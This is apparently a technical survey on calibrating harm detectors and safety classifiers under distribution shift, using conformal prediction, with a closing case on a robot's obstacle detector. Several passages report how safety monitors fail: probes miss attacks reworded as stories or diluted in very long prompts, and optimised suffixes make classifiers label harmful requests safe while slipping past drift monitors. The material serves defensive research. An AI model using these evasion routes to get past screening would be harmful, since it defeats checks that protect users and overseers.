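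Unlabelled traffic isn't a safe substitute for known harmless prompts when resetting a threshold, because the share of harmful prompts can change. Shire and Kim kept the threshold at the same rank among the scores of ordinary traffic. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, harmful prompts took up more of the top ranks and pushed the threshold up. The false-positive rate fell to 0.12–0.31 times the target, and detection fell to at most 32%.

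Resetting the threshold controls false positives but not misses. In the normal-distribution example, a reset would move the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.3, and detection would fall from 93% back to 75%. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the reset lowered detection from 79.1% to 35.1%, below the 39.6% before the update. To bound the miss rate, the team would have to score labelled harmful prompts with the new model and check that these prompts still resemble the harmful ones it receives.

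### From curated prompts to real users

A threshold can also fail while the model stays the same. *Beyond AUROC* takes jailbreak detectors calibrated on 200 Dolly prompts and applies their thresholds to harmless messages from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts from real chatbot users. This table shows the results for a linear probe on four older chat models at a target false-positive rate of 5%, with detection averaged over 12 types of jailbreak.

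| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False positives on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Detected, Dolly threshold | Detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, the measured false-positive rate would sometimes exceed 5% by chance even if real users wrote prompts like those in Dolly. The paper puts the 95% limit for such chance results at about 9%, and every false-positive rate in the table is higher. A control experiment with another detector, MTK, also suggests that sample size is not the main cause. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

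The probe's training probably widened the gap. Of its 800 harmless training examples, 300 came from Dolly, so it had learned to give low scores to prompts of this kind. The calibration prompts were not among those examples, but they were still more like the training data than real users' messages were. The training can't be the whole explanation, because a simple filter for unusual text and a detector based on the model's gradients also exceeded 5% on both sets of real messages for all four models.

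Calibrating on ToxicChat brought the probe's false-positive rate close to the target on other ToxicChat messages, but it also reduced average detection by 20 to 36 percentage points. Much of the high detection with the Dolly threshold had therefore come from accepting more false positives than real users could have tolerated. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the probe detected between 19% and 42% of the attacks on average.

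Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat transferred better between those two datasets than thresholds set on Dolly transferred to either, but still imperfectly. Imperfect transfer can greatly change the detection rate when the scores for one type of attack are close together. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of attacks that append a specially optimised string of characters when its false-positive rate was 5.4%, and all of them when it was 7.6%. With 200 independent calibration prompts and a 5% target, the true false-positive rate typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points between calibration samples, so the random choice of prompts could determine whether this detector catches most of these attacks or few of them.

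### When prompts get longer

Prompts can also change in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold on short prompts by minimising a weighted average of errors that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed requests. These thresholds have no finite-sample guarantee, even for short prompts.

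The researchers then tested the probes on very long prompts that combined ordinary or harmful requests with code from software repositories. Those with ordinary requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probes differ mainly in how they combine the scores of individual tokens.

| Probe | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
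| Linear, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention, learned weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads, highest scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention, highest average in a 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

Averaging over tokens makes a short attack hard to detect in a long prompt. A 100-token attack makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects a plain average. An attention probe can give important tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh them. Kramár and colleagues' results show attention probes raising too few alarms on long inputs, although they write at one point that the probes raise too many.

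Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm, as with the agents that ran for many steps. The rolling attention probe worked well on both short and long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. Kramár and colleagues selected it after comparing test results, so its figures may slightly overstate its performance. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked but took 22 times the resources.

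A team could also set separate thresholds for different ranges of prompt length. Each range would need its own harmless prompts, at least 299 of them for a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. This would fix the MultiMax probe's false alarms but reduce its detection rate by an unknown amount. It would probably do little for the linear probe, because averaging over a long prompt dilutes an attack until the prompt scores almost the same as a harmless one.

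Calibrating on harmless prompts also doesn't reveal whether a detector misses more attacks when attackers change their wording. The rolling attention probe missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks but 42.5% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests by reading their text, also missed 8.6% of the ordinary attacks but fewer of the rewritten ones, 20.7%.

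## What can be repaired under distribution shift without new labels

Shire and Kim could reset a threshold after a model update because they knew that their stored prompts were harmless. A team whose users have changed often has only an unlabelled log of recent inputs. Several methods can use such a log to restore coverage or limit its loss, but each needs an assumption about how the new data relate to the old. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove that without such an assumption, even unlimited unlabelled data cannot determine the threshold that each class needs. They also work out how many new labels are enough to determine it.

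### How much coverage a small shift can remove

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is d, coverage falls by at most d, because coverage is the probability of the event that the prediction set contains the true answer. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives this bound and notes that d is impractical to estimate without access to the two densities.

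Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the examples:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here Z is the sequence of n calibration examples followed by the new one, Zⁱ is the same sequence with the i-th example and the new one swapped, and d_TV is the total variation distance. The weights wᵢ, between 0 and 1, set how much each calibration score counts towards the threshold. They must be fixed before anyone sees the data, and ordinary conformal prediction sets them all to 1. For independent examples, each swap changes the distribution by at most 2d − d², so this bound allows coverage to fall by almost two percentage points when d is 0.01, rather than one.

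The weights help when data drift gradually. Suppose a team has collected 1,000 independent labelled examples over time, and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 between one example and the next. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall 10 percentage points below its target. If each example counts 0.99 times as much as the one after it, the bound allows a fall of about 2 points. However, this weighting makes the calibration set count as about 100 examples, so the threshold is infinite for any error level below 1%.

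A one-point loss of coverage can include every instance of a rare concept. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and a detector misses 5% of them. Attackers then switch to a wording that the detector always scores as harmless, while the harmless requests stay the same. This moves 1% of the distribution, so d is 0.01. The miss rate rises from 5% to 100%, which is an increase from 5 to 100 missed attacks per 10,000 requests. Marginal coverage falls by only 0.95 points, which is within the bound.

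If a concept's prevalence π stays the same, a shift of d can raise its miss rate by up to d/π. At a prevalence of 1%, a team that wants to limit the rise to one percentage point needs to know that d is at most 0.0001.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) improves the coverage bound by replacing total variation with the often much smaller Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This still requires labels, because coverage depends on the nonconformity score of the true answer, which can't be computed for a new input without knowing that answer.

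### When only the mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by reweighting the calibration scores. Let w(x) be the ratio of the input's probability (or density) in deployment to that in calibration. For a new input x, calibration example i gets the weight

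pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)]

and the new input's own share, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to a score of infinity. The threshold is the smallest score at which the weights of all scores up to that point add up to at least 1 − α. If w is known exactly, coverage is at least 1 − α.

Suppose that 80 of 100 calibration requests are short and 20 are long, matching the shares in the calibration distribution. In deployment, 20% are short and 80% are long. Then w is 0.25 for short requests and 4 for long ones, and the calibration weights add up to 100. A new long request raises the sum to 104. For 90% coverage, the calibration scores above the threshold can have a total weight of at most 6.4, enough for one long request and nine short ones. Ordinary conformal prediction would allow any nine requests above the threshold, even if all were long.

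This correction makes the threshold depend mainly on 20 examples. The effective sample size, commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 100 to about 31, so coverage varies more between calibration sets. Tibshirani and colleagues saw the same effect when they predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections from their shape and the airflow. With a 90% target, average coverage over 5,000 random splits was 82.2% after an artificial covariate shift. Weighting with the true ratios raised the average to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits than it did without the shift.

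The theorem also requires that the calibration distribution include every kind of input that occurs in deployment, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) restates. A team that screens text will find it hard to meet both this condition and the assumption about labels. If x is the full text of a request, the assumption about labels is plausible, because the same words usually deserve the same label. But new attacks may have no counterpart in the calibration data, and the ratio is practically impossible to estimate for whole texts. If x is instead a short summary, such as the detector's score, the ratio is easy to estimate, but the assumption about labels may fail, because requests with a score of 0.3 might have been mostly harmless last year and mostly harmful now.

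Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried a version of this correction on four classifiers of harmful prompts. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with 86 million parameters each, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion. Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones by their embeddings (the classifier's internal representations of them) and used its odds, limited to between 0.1 and 10, as the ratio w. The table shows coverage of the true label after three shifts, without and with weighting, for a target of 90%.

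| Classifier | Public jailbreak prompts | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Attacks with optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 47% → 53% |

For every classifier except DeBERTa, the regression separated old and new prompts perfectly. All the calibration prompts therefore received the same minimum weight of 0.1, so the weighting could not correct for the shift. The small gains are at least partly an artifact of the implementation, which gave the new prompt a fixed weight of 1 and so raised the threshold slightly.

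If old and new prompts really had nothing in common, the correct weights would have put almost all the weight on the new prompt, so the threshold would have been infinite and every set would have contained both answers. Limiting the weights kept the threshold finite and hid this problem. Some of the apparent separation was probably due to overfitting. When Leong split one set of unshifted prompts at random, a regression on Text-Moderation's 768-dimensional embeddings classified 94% of its training examples correctly but did little better than chance on held-out ones.

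Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again. A team could detect the collapse without labels, because all the weights would be equal, but it would need labels to check whether weights that had not collapsed were right.

Even perfect weights would not have guaranteed coverage in these experiments, because the change was not a pure covariate shift: all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted ones were labelled harmful. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets, so the higher coverage may have come from returning both answers more often.

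### When only the class proportions change

In label shift, the opposite case, the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses the same weighting with w(y) = q(y)/p(y), where p(y) and q(y) are the shares of class y in calibration and deployment. If harmful requests rise from 1% to 3% of traffic, each harmful calibration example gets a weight of 3 and each harmless one about 0.98. The new input's label is unknown, so the method computes a separate threshold for each candidate label, using that label's weight for the new input.

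Coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of calibration examples if the class shares are known. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this for estimated shares only in the limit, as the data used for the estimate grow without bound. In their test on wine-quality data, estimated weights did slightly worse than the true ones but much better than no correction.

A team can estimate the new class shares from unlabelled data. Suppose a detector flags 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. When 1% of requests are harmful, it flags 5.75% of all traffic. If that figure rises to 7.25%, the new harmful share π satisfies 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.0725, so π is 3%. With more than two classes, the estimate requires that no class's input distribution be a weighted combination of the others'. Lecestre (2025) calls this condition linear independence in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*.

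But the share of flagged traffic would also rise to 7.25% if harmful requests stayed at 1% and the false-positive rate rose from 5% to about 6.5%. The team would then correct for an increase in harmful requests that never happened, because the estimate assumes that nothing changed within the classes.

If that assumption holds, thresholds calibrated separately for each class need no correction. Han and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10 and 60 classes, where average coverage in the weakest class stayed between 88.7% and 89.2% for a target of 90%.

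### Correcting errors as they arrive

Gibbs and Candès make no assumption about the shift in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method adjusts the error level after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 if the prediction set at time t missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the next error level by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.1 percentage points. The level therefore settles only if about one prediction in ten misses.

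If the level falls below 0, the method returns every answer and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the method returns no answers and must miss. The level thus always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and adding up the updates over T predictions gives

|average error − α| ≤ [max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT)

With a starting level of 10%, the bound is 91/T after T predictions, so after 9,100 predictions the average error is within one percentage point of the target. This holds for any sequence of data, even one an attacker chose.

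However, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee, because it covers only the average over the stream. A rule that ignored its input, returning both answers nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time, would also average 10% error. Like marginal coverage, the guarantee puts no useful limit on the miss rate for a rare concept.

The method also needs the true answer after each prediction. A team could control misses by updating the error level only on harmful requests, but it would have to find out which ones the detector missed. If people review only flagged requests, they find only the harmful requests that the detector caught. The method would then record no errors, keep raising the error level and miss more and more harmful requests. To avoid this, the team also needs labels for a random sample of unflagged requests.

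### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Han and colleagues ask what a team can do with unlimited labelled data from the old environment and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new one. They keep the nonconformity score fixed and allow the labels in the new environment to depend on the inputs in any way. The goal is coverage of at least 1 − α in every class, with prediction sets no larger than necessary. Without the size condition, a rule could meet the goal without any labels by always returning every class.

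A two-class example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a detector of harmful requests processes 10,000 new requests:

- 200 have outputs spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Half of these are harmful, regardless of their exact output.
- 100 use unfamiliar slang and have outputs of about 0.3.
- The other 9,700 have outputs below 0.1 and are harmless.

In the first world, the slang is innocent. All 100 harmful requests have outputs above 0.8, and a threshold of 0.82 misses 10 of them. In the second world, attackers use the slang as a code, and all 100 requests that contain it are harmful too. The same threshold now misses 110 of the 200 harmful requests. To miss at most 10% of them, or 20 requests, the threshold has to be about 0.3.

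The unlabelled data are identical in both worlds, so any rule that doesn't use new labels treats the requests the same way in both. To miss at most 10% in the second world, the rule must include "harmful" in its answer for at least 80 of the slang requests. In the first world, those 80 inclusions are all unnecessary.

The general result has the same form. Let m be the share of inputs in the doubtful group and θ the share of the class that this group would make up in the second world. If θ is greater than α, a rule that is valid in both worlds returns at least

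β = m(θ − α)/θ

more answers per input in the first world than the best rule for that world. In the example, m is 0.01 and θ is 0.5, so β is 0.008, or 80 answers per 10,000 requests.

When a concept is rare, this matters even if the doubtful group is small. With 100 known harmful requests in 10,000 and a 10% limit on misses, 12 doubtful requests can push θ above the limit. More unlabelled data would show more precisely how common the slang is, but not what it means. Adapting the detector to unlabelled inputs, as Mao and colleagues did with forecast images, wouldn't show what it means either, because the adapted detector would also be identical in both worlds.

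The proof allows any relationship between inputs and labels, so it doesn't rule out guarantees that assume covariate or label shift. If the old data included the slang and labelled it innocent, assuming covariate shift would select the first world. The theorem shows that this choice comes from the assumption, and that the assumption can't be checked with unlabelled data.

### How many labels it takes

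The remedy is to label some data from the new environment. Han and colleagues apply the high-confidence rule from the section on alarm thresholds to each of the K classes, with an allowed failure probability of δ/(2K) per class. A class with too few labels for a finite threshold is always included. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K classes then simultaneously have coverage of at least 1 − α. The table gives the smallest number of labels needed for finite thresholds at 90% coverage and 95% confidence.

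| Classes | Labels per class | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 84 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 |
| 345 | 91 | 31,395 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 101,000 |

The number of labels needed per class grows only with the logarithm of K, so going from 2 classes to 1,000 multiplies it by about 2.4. The 2 in δ/(2K) sets aside half of the failure probability for a second guarantee, that the thresholds are not too conservative. A team that only wanted coverage could use δ/K, which reduces the labels needed per class from 74 to 68.

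These minimum numbers give valid but very cautious thresholds, each equal to the highest score in its class. Getting close to the best threshold takes far more labels. Han and colleagues' proof includes a formula for how many: coverage in every class exceeds 1 − α by at most η if each class has at least 2 log(2K/δ)/η² labels and a finite threshold. For η = 5 percentage points, the formula gives about 3,500 labels per class with two classes and about 6,200 with 60. It overestimates the number needed, and an exact binomial calculation gives fewer than 1,000 for two classes. Halving η roughly quadruples the number in either calculation.

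Han and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this growth rate when the number of labels per class is fixed in advance. If ε is the allowed error in the thresholds, the total number of labels must grow in proportion to Kε⁻² log K. The proof groups the classes into pairs and gives each pair a hidden sign, plus or minus, which shifts the two score distributions slightly in opposite directions. Accurate thresholds for every class therefore reveal every sign. With n labels for a pair, the chance of getting its sign wrong is at least of order e^(−Cε²n) for some constant C. For all K/2 signs to be right at once, this chance must be of order 1/K or less, so n must be at least of order ε⁻² log K.

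These counts assume that the team can collect examples of each class directly. If it labels a random stream instead, collecting enough examples of rare classes takes much longer. For two classes, one with a prevalence of 1%, the paper's sufficient condition for finite thresholds at the same coverage and confidence is met at 9,800 labelled requests. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, an average of 59% of the thresholds were still infinite after the team had labelled 31,395 examples from the stream.

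### Good averages and failing classes

Han and colleagues also tested thresholds on real shifts, after calibrating them on labelled data from the old environment with a target of 90%. Each cell in the next table gives the figure for a single threshold shared by all classes, followed by the figure for separate thresholds for each class.

| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Weakest tenth of classes | Weakest class | Average set size |
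|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 73.5% → 81.0% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Human actions, new sensor | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0% → 0.1% | 0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Small photographs, added noise | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 56.4% → 70.6% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 81.5% → 89.3% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
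| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

In the change from clip art to photographs, average coverage with a single threshold was 98.1%, well above the target, but one class had coverage of only 19.2%. A team that monitored only the average would have seen an improvement. Separate thresholds mostly fixed coverage for this class, but they had no effect with the new sensor. For sketches, they reduced coverage for the weakest tenth of classes and almost tripled the size of the prediction sets. Nobody could have predicted from the thresholds alone which outcome would occur. The experiments don't prove the theorem, because nobody knows what kind of shift each data set contains.

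A few new labels did not help either. In a separate test on new people performing the 60 actions, ordinary conformal thresholds based on 19 new labels per class had 75.7% coverage in the weakest tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% for thresholds based on the old data. Thresholds from new labels became better at about 42 labels per class. The high-confidence rule needed 74 labels per class to give every class a finite threshold. Its prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as the ordinary method's at 79 labels per class and 2.25 times as large at 149.

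### Detecting that exchangeability has broken

Labels are expensive, so a team may want to collect them only when something has changed. A conformal martingale is a running test of exchangeability that works like a series of bets. Each new score gets a p-value, the share of scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

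κp^(κ − 1)

where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.3, a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves the wealth, while a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. For uniform p-values the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the test runs.

Leong's version compares each score with a fixed set of 500 harmless prompts, starts a new series of bets at every step and keeps the latest 50 running. This loses the guarantee over long streams because all the p-values depend on the same 500 scores and every new series is another chance for a false alarm. In simulations, at most 1% of unshifted streams triggered an alarm, but this was an easy test because those streams were drawn from the same 500 scores. With κ = 0.3, Leong's version detected every shift for the two small classifiers but only 57–77%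 of shifts for the two large ones.

Leong's main experiment used a simpler monitor, which measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the first 100 or 200 scores and the latest 100 or 200. Each of 800 simulated streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections. The monitor raised an alarm on all 800 streams, and 86.8% of these were valid detections. In the other 106 cases, the alarm came too early or a matching stream without a shift also triggered one. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. For Llama Guard, the delay was longest on prompts that mixed languages, at 94 prompts.

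These were large shifts, from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier would have triggered the alarm. Leong acknowledges that the experiment tests whether the alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. False alarms would also be a problem in practice. They occurred in 2–9.5% of unshifted streams of 500 prompts, depending on the classifier. At 2%, a service with 100,000 prompts a day would have about four false alarms daily. DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a more varied mix of harmless prompts, and recalibrating on that mix reduced it to 2.6%.

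Small shifts are harder to detect. In a simulation where shifted prompts made up a constant share of the stream, the monitor detected at least 80% of shifts only when that share was at least 20%. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at a 4% share, the lowest tested, after about 930 prompts. A change confined to a concept with 1% prevalence would affect only about 1% of prompts, which is below the range tested.

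The monitor also missed attacks that worked. Leong selected 22 prompts with optimised suffixes that had made DeBERTa classify harmful requests as safe. Most of these prompts scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless prompts, so the distribution of scores barely changed and the monitor failed to detect the attacks in 38 of 40 runs. When it used Llama Guard's scores for the same prompts, it raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs, because the suffixes had not caused that classifier to misclassify the requests.

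## From a calibrated obstacle detector to a safety case

The shifts in the previous section came from outside the system, from new users, new sensors or new attacks. A robot that acts on its detector's output causes a shift itself, because the route it chooses determines what its camera captures next. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, address this problem for a four-legged robot crossing a room full of chairs. They derive a bound on collisions from the detector's error bound, which is the kind of claim a safety case needs. Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) extended the work under the same title.

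### How a robot changes what it sees

The robot's depth camera feeds a pre-trained network that draws a box around each object, and a planner finds a path between the boxes. Suppose a team drives the robot through many rooms to collect calibration images, finds that extending the boxes by 5 cm on every side would cover the chairs in most of them, and adds this margin. The gaps between the boxes are now narrower, so the planner takes different routes, and the camera sees chairs from angles that were rare in the calibration images. The new images are not exchangeable with the calibration images, although the rooms, chairs and network are the same.

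Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. Recalibrating on the new routes may not solve it, because a new margin would change the routes again.

### One score for each room

Their method, PwC, takes the route out of the calibration.

1. Collect independent examples of the rooms in which the robot will work. The researchers built 400 simulated rooms, each 8 metres square, with one to five chairs modelled on real furniture.
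2. In each room, run the detector from a fixed set of 2,000 robot states, which are combinations of position and velocity.
3. Find the smallest margin that makes the boxes cover every visible obstacle from all of these states. This margin is the room's nonconformity score.
4. Set a threshold from the 400 scores, and add that margin to every box in deployment.

If A is the visible occupied space and B the predicted boxes, the score of a room is

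U = min{q : A ⊆ B + q from every state s}

Each room contributes one score, so the room is the exchangeable unit. If a new room's score is at or below the threshold, the boxes are right from every state in the set, whichever ones the robot visits.

The researchers wanted 99% confidence that, with the particular threshold they had set, the boxes would fail in at most 15% of rooms. The order-statistic rule from the section on alarm thresholds puts that threshold at about the 44th-largest of the 400 scores, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would use the 60th-largest. The resulting margin was 0.75 metres, compared with 0.05 metres for a baseline that bounded the error averaged over rooms and states.

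With 0.75 metres added on each side, a chair half a metre wide takes up two metres of the map. The robot recovers free space by treating a spot as occupied only if every view so far shows it as occupied. This is safe because the boxes in a good room contain every chair from every state at once, so the overlap of several views does too. A bound on the error rate per image would not be enough. If a detector independently missed a chair in 5% of images, the chair would stay on the map after 20 views only 36% of the time.

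In the last step, the planner keeps the robot inside the space that the map shows as free and out of any state from which a collision would be unavoidable. If the boxes are right, the free space contains no chairs, so the robot hits none. Collisions therefore happen in at most 15% of new rooms.

The printed proof defines the dangerous event as all of the occupied space lying inside the predicted free space. This definition would exclude a case where the detector misses only half of a chair. But the calibration step rules out any overlap between the occupied space and the predicted free space, so the conclusion holds once the definition is corrected.

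The theorem also has conditions that the calibration can't check:

- New rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms.
- Obstacles don't move.
- The planner is safe whenever the detections are right. For this it has to know the robot's position and motion well enough, and treat hidden areas as unknown, since the score counts only visible obstacles.

A smaller gap is that the bound doesn't strictly apply to images taken from positions between the 2,000 that the calibration covered. The robot takes a new image about every half second, and some of these probably come from such positions.

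### What happened in the simulated and real rooms

Mei and colleagues tested the method in 100 new simulated rooms. They varied the closed-loop shift by changing how much weight the planner gave to the remaining distance to the goal. A trial counted as a misdetection if the map showed part of a chair as free space at any point.

| Method | Weight on remaining distance | Collisions | Rooms with a misdetection |
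|---|---|---|---|
| Average-error baseline | 1 | 14% | 54% |
| Average-error baseline | 10 | 2% | 64% |
| PwC | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| PwC | 10 | 0% | 2% |

The baseline had the same 15% target but exceeded it by a wide margin under both planners. In another comparison, PwC's misdetection rate was 7%, still within the target. If the 100 rooms are independent, observing no collisions means the true collision rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

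In this table, the baseline's collisions fell from 14% to 2% while its misdetections rose, although the paper concludes that a larger shift leads to more collisions for the baseline. A missed chair causes a collision only if the robot's path crosses it. Collision counts from one planner are therefore weak evidence about the detector, and collisions could increase if a team later changes the planner, even with the same detector.

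PwC trades some usefulness for safety. It reached the goal in 90% of rooms. A heuristic that widened the boxes based on the network's own uncertainty reached it in 97%, but had a 3% collision rate and misdetections in 67% of rooms. When the chairs stood at odd angles, PwC's margin grew to 1.10 metres and the robot often got stuck. Replacing the boxes with a network that predicts the shape of the occupied space improved the success rate by 46% according to the paper's abstract, or 40% according to its results section, and collisions stayed within the target.

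On a real robot, the researchers used the threshold from simulation in 30 rooms with physical chairs. PwC avoided collisions in 27 of them and the baseline in 15. Dixit and colleagues write that this demonstrates their confidence bound holds in real environments, but that claim is too strong. Three collisions in 30 rooms are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 24%. The theorem also doesn't cover these rooms, which had four to eight chairs, some arranged to form narrow passages or hide the goal, while the calibration rooms had one to five in random positions. The result is still an encouraging test of transfer from simulation.

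Mei and colleagues report that PwC reduced misdetections on the real robot by 93.3%. The baseline had misdetections in all 30 rooms, so PwC must have had them in two. At least one of the three collisions therefore happened in a room where the detector made no recorded error. Something else failed there, perhaps the planner, the model of the robot's motion or the robot's estimate of its position.

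In another 15 rooms, the robot moved at an average of 1.5 metres per second instead of 0.4. It collided in three (20%), while the baseline collided in ten. The 15% limit may still have held, since a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would collide in at least three of 15 rooms about 40% of the time.

### The argument and its premises

Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For a delivery robot with a 5% limit, the core of a safety case might be:

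1. In at least 95% of rooms, the calibrated boxes cover every visible obstacle from every position.
2. If they do, the space that the map shows as free is really free.
3. If that space is free, the robot doesn't hit anything.
4. The robot therefore has a collision in at most 5% of rooms.

Conformal prediction justifies only step 1, and only for rooms exchangeable with the calibration rooms. Step 2 follows from geometry. Step 3 relies on control theory and tests of the robot, and the unexplained collision shows that this step needs separate evidence. The writer of the safety case also has to defend several premises that the calibration scores do not support.

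The concept has to include the hazard. PwC detects occupied space, and its definition of safety covers only collisions. A staircase going down is dangerous because the space is empty, so a robot could fall down it without violating the bound. Similarly, the detector of harmful requests can satisfy its bound and still miss a kind of harm that the definition of "harmful" left out.

The labels have to be right. In a simulator, the positions of the chairs are known exactly, but truth probes and harm detectors have no equally exact source of labels.

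The calibration units have to represent the places where the detector will be deployed. Four hundred rooms with a few chairs provide little evidence about how it will perform in a warehouse with shelves. The writer of the safety case can support this premise by sampling rooms at random from customers' buildings, which is expensive, or by arguing that the simulated rooms are at least as difficult, which requires judgement.

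The guarantee requires that nothing relevant has changed since calibration. A new camera or an updated network is easy to notice, but people also adapt to machines. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Office workers might likewise start leaving chairs in the corridor because the robot always stops. Calibrating over every position in a room wouldn't help, because the rooms would have changed.

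Doubts about these premises can outweigh the statistical error. Suppose the writer is 90% sure that they all hold and makes no claim about what happens if they don't. The probability of a collision in a new room is then at most 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Tightening the conformal bound from 5% to 1% would reduce this only to 10.9%. Raising confidence in the premises to 98% instead would reduce it to 6.9%, so the team should probably check whether its rooms are representative before it works on a tighter bound.

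### Five per cent over a hundred rooms

If the probability of a detection failure is at most 5% in each room, then over 100 new rooms the expected number with a failure is at most five. This holds whether or not the rooms are independent, because expectations add. The actual number can be higher, and how likely that is depends on how the rooms are related.

The chance of no failures in 100 rooms depends on whether the rooms are independent. If they are, and the true failure rate is 5%, the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If the rooms all belong to one hotel chain and have the same furniture, failures might occur together, with a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 100. The expected number of failures is five in both cases, but the risk to an insurer is very different.

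A team that wants a 95% chance of no failures in 100 independent rooms needs a true failure rate of about 0.05% per room. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence would take at least 5,841 calibration rooms, far more than PwC's 400, and the threshold would have to be the largest calibration score.

The bound also applies per room, not per trip or per hour, which limits what it means for a single customer. A robot that spends a year in one office counts as one sampled room, and if that room is among the 5%, the detector can make the same mistake there every day. The writer can convert the bound into a rate per trip or per hour only by recording how often the robot reaches the positions from which the detector fails.

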